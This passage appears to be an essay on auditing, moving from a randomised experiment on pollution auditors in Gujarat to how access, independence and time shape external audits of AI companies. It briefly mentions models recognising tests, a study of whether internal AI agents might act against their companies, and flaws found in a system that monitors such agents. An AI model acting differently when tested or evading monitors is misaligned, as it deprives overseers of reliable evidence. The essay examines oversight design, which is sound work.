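Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report what happened when they changed this arrangement. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and, for 2009 and 2010, put a random half of them under new rules:

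- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat 20% of the readings, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, the half of the auditors whose readings best matched these back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

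Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke, while back-checks found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant complied. The new rules cut that share by about 80%.

These figures also give a rough detection probability. Under the old rules, 44.3% of back-checks exceeded the limit but only 15.5% of audit readings did, so auditors reported about 35% of the violations. Under the new rules, they reported about 86%. Both groups were scheduled for three visits a year.

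About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules. The dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties, made most of the cuts.

The new rules didn't work by attracting more honest auditors. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under the old and new rules at once, and the improvement still appeared when Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's audits under the new rules with its audits under the old ones.

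It is less clear which of the new rules produced the results, because the plants got all of them together. Plants under the old rules paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the readings. The new fee covered the cost of taking them, so the experiment also increased audit effort.

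The experiment is therefore strong evidence that we can learn little from the number of scheduled visits alone, but weaker evidence that independence matters more than effort. It also concerned readings that a second person could repeat exactly, and did not cover the different problem of an honest auditor overlooking a bias in a hiring tool.

Back-checks would be easy to copy in AI audits. The example firm could pay a second tester to repeat a random fifth of the matched-CV tests on its screening tool. The central pool would be harder to copy, since someone has to run it and make companies contribute. Under the White House accord, each company hires its own auditor. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, and for standard contract terms that stop companies from seeking out lenient auditors.

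### Who records violations

Auditors can get different results even when they follow the same checklist. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at factories that supply other companies. Auditors recorded fewer violations when their team was less trained, less experienced or all male. They also recorded fewer when one of them had audited the factory before, and when the factory, rather than its customer, paid for the audit.

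Nobody assigned these auditors to factories at random, so some teams may have visited worse factories than others. Teams that recorded more violations may also have been stricter rather than more observant. But the pattern fits the Gujarat results on payment, and it shows a weakness of the audit day as a unit, since a novice's day counts the same as an expert's.

The IAF's MD 5 lets a certifier cut audit time because it already knows the client, but the result on repeat visits suggests a risk in doing so. If returning auditors tend to record fewer violations, the client gets a shorter audit from people who are less likely to report a problem. A certifier could keep the time saving and avoid some of this risk by sending a new auditor who has read the client's old file.

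### What each kind of access can establish

Auditors can have three main kinds of access to an AI system. With black-box access, the auditor can only give the model inputs and read its outputs. Access to internals adds the model's weights and activations, and sometimes its training data. Access to company records covers documents, logs and interviews with staff.

| Access | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
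|---|---|---|
| Black-box | That the model can do something, or misbehaves, because the auditor has seen it happen | Whether a clean result reflects safety, weak elicitation or a model that suspects a test |
| Internals | What the model learned in training, and signs that it recognises a test | Whether anyone at the company acts on warnings |
| Company records | Which models exist, who uses them, who approved a release and what the company knew | How a model behaves in situations that nobody has recorded |

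The first two kinds of access can differ a lot. In the experiments with planted flaws, the team that could only talk to the model worked longest and was the only one to fail.

Records also vary in what they prove. Gomez and colleagues separate structural information, such as organisation charts and policies, from procedural, operational and technical information. A chart can show that a safety committee has the power to stop a release. An auditor needs incident records or interviews to learn whether the committee has ever used that power, and monitoring logs to learn whether the committee had the facts.

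Until recently, outside testers often saw only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists three problems with this. A model can do damage inside the company long before release, many risks depend on the company's procedures, and models may recognise tests. Apollo argues that such testing couldn't have caught the hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Apollo sells evaluation services and wants embedded access, but its argument about timing doesn't depend on its motives, because testing can't prevent an incident that has already happened.

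Auditing the example firm requires much less access. The auditor can work with matched CVs and the firm's own log of recruiters' decisions, and doesn't need the supplier's model weights.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic announced on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. The six METR staff have company equipment and workspace in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto the publication of their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

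OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, the research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies models' internals. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask to delay publication.

Four evaluators with different specialities are less likely to all miss the same fault. But an agreed scope can leave a problem outside everyone's remit, while a team with broad access can follow up whatever it finds. METR works at both companies, so a blind spot in its methods could affect both audits.

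Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is not independent enough and has access that Anthropic can revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Gyges argues that an accountant in that position would probably have to withdraw. The essay appeared a month before the October announcement, but its main complaint still applies despite the headcount and the right to redact, because the company still decides whether the arrangement continues.

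In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture would have a lot to lose if Anthropic ended the partnership, which is the kind of dependence that the Gujarat experiment was designed to remove.

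### METR's review of the August risk report

On November 5, METR published two documents from its investigation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. They show what inside access can add. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the investigation for 11 weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is roughly 140 audit days. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use.

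The public version of Anthropic's August risk report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also had the private version, which was less certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

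METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The public report's wording matched the central estimate of the acceleration in R&D, but understated the acceleration mainly by omitting the uncertainty around that estimate.

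An auditor with access to both the public and private reports probably needed only hours to notice that the private one was written with less certainty. An outsider could not have learned this from the public report alone, even after studying it for a year.

METR's broader finding is less clear-cut. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at released models could argue that the pace hadn't changed, apart from one jump. Scores for unreleased models ruled that out. But Anthropic had already published speed-up estimates of at least 1.5 and about 1.7 in documents accompanying its models, so a careful outsider had reason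 to suspect that the pace had increased.

Outsiders might also have found the answer by waiting, because companies eventually release some of their internal models. Access provided it sooner, perhaps by months, which is valuable when the finding is that progress has doubled in speed. But outsiders could hardly have estimated the cause at any date. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, and it needed internal data on computing power and staff to rule out other explanations.

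METR had reviewed the same part of Anthropic's February report with less access. It published an original and an updated version of that review, and the updated one anticipated revisions that METR expected Anthropic to make to the public report (METR, 2026). METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists the evidence from its first review, including five passages missing from the public version, a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. The documents and answers were enough to assess Anthropic's argument, but METR needed the data to produce its own estimate.

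### Evidence that readers can't check

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what was missing. Readers therefore know that the public evidence is incomplete, but they can't judge what was removed.

The auditor's independence matters more as access gets deeper, because a critic can repeat a public test but has to trust the evaluator when the evidence is secret. One member of METR's team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

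Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic, only free use of its models. But METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. So an evaluator that accepts no fee can still depend on the client's goodwill, because it needs access to do the work.

Deep access doesn't always lead to heavy redaction. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. However, that study was about whether AI agents inside the companies might act against them, which is less useful for competitors to know than how fast a company's research is moving.

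### Access without time

METR's investigation suggests that the number of days still matters. The team had excellent sources by the standards of outside evaluators and still needed about 140 audit days. Even then, it would not have been surprised if the true acceleration were 1.3 or 3. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and a team with a week would have had less chance to test them against each other.

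Embedding evaluators also adds a lot of time. Six people working 220 days each would supply 1,320 audit days a year. ISO/IEC 42006 gives even an AI producer with 10,000 people in the AI life cycle only 28 base days for its first audit. If METR finds more at Anthropic than a certifier would, that comparison won't show whether the access or the extra time was responsible.

Even employee-like access has gaps. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models during the investigation. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety. METR had enough people and time for that check but could not reach a conclusion without the data.

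A short exercise can find vulnerabilities but leave the fixes unverified. METR and the research group Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors its internal AI agents. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected live systems, but METR has not verified this, which would take renewed access and more time.

An auditor's expertise limits how useful access and time are. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, argues that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reports. An auditor who can't interpret training data gains little from access to it.

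### Substitutes or complements?

Time and access can be complements or substitutes, depending on the fault. They are complements if each makes the other more valuable, and substitutes if more of one makes up for less of the other.

Some faults can't show up from outside at all. Let *a* be the share of faults that the auditor's access exposes, and suppose each day halves the chance of missing an exposed fault. After *t* days, the detection probability is

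*d* = *a* × (1 − ½ᵗ).

The table compares an auditor whose access exposes 30% of faults with one whose access exposes 90%. Both figures are invented.

| Audit days | Access exposes 30% | Access exposes 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 45% |
| 3 | 26% | 79% |
| 10 | 30% | 90% |

Going from one day to three adds 11 percentage points with poor access and 34 with good access. Time and access are complements here, because an auditor who can see three times as much gains three times as much from each day. With poor access, the auditor can never get past 30%, and almost reaches it in ten days. Good access adds nothing unless the auditor spends time using it.

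Other faults can be found without access to internals, but more slowly, so access can substitute for time. If an auditor with access finds such a fault four times as fast, one day with access is worth four days without it. The chocolate-loving model may be an example, since its creators believed that conversation alone could eventually have revealed the flaw.

The example firm could have both kinds of fault. With black-box access, an auditor can find gender bias in the screening tool by testing more CVs, and reading the tool's instructions might shorten the search. To find out whether the recruiter approves every rejection without reading it, the auditor needs the decision log, and extra days of CV tests can't replace it. The contract should therefore list the questions the audit has to answer and the access each one requires before the certifier quotes a number of days.

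An experiment could show how common each case is. Researchers would plant faults, then randomly assign each auditor a short or long audit with shallow or deep access. If extra time raises detection more with deep access than with shallow access, time and access are complements for those faults. At the table's rates for one-day and three-day audits, the experiment would need about 115 audits in each of the four groups.

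That is far too many for human teams, but AI auditors could do it now. The largest experiment with them compared many sets of tools, but capped every investigation at 25,000 tokens of output. Repeating half the investigations with a much higher cap would allow the effect of better tools to be compared with the effect of longer investigations, at least for faults in models.

For faults in organisations, an accreditation body could adapt the Gujarat experiment. It could randomly assign certifiers to one group of clients, order back-checks for a second, and add audit days for a third. A fourth group would get both a randomly assigned certifier and the extra days, and a fifth would get no changes. Duflo and colleagues tested their rules as a package, but this design would show how much each change achieves alone and whether extra days help more when clients can't choose their certifier.
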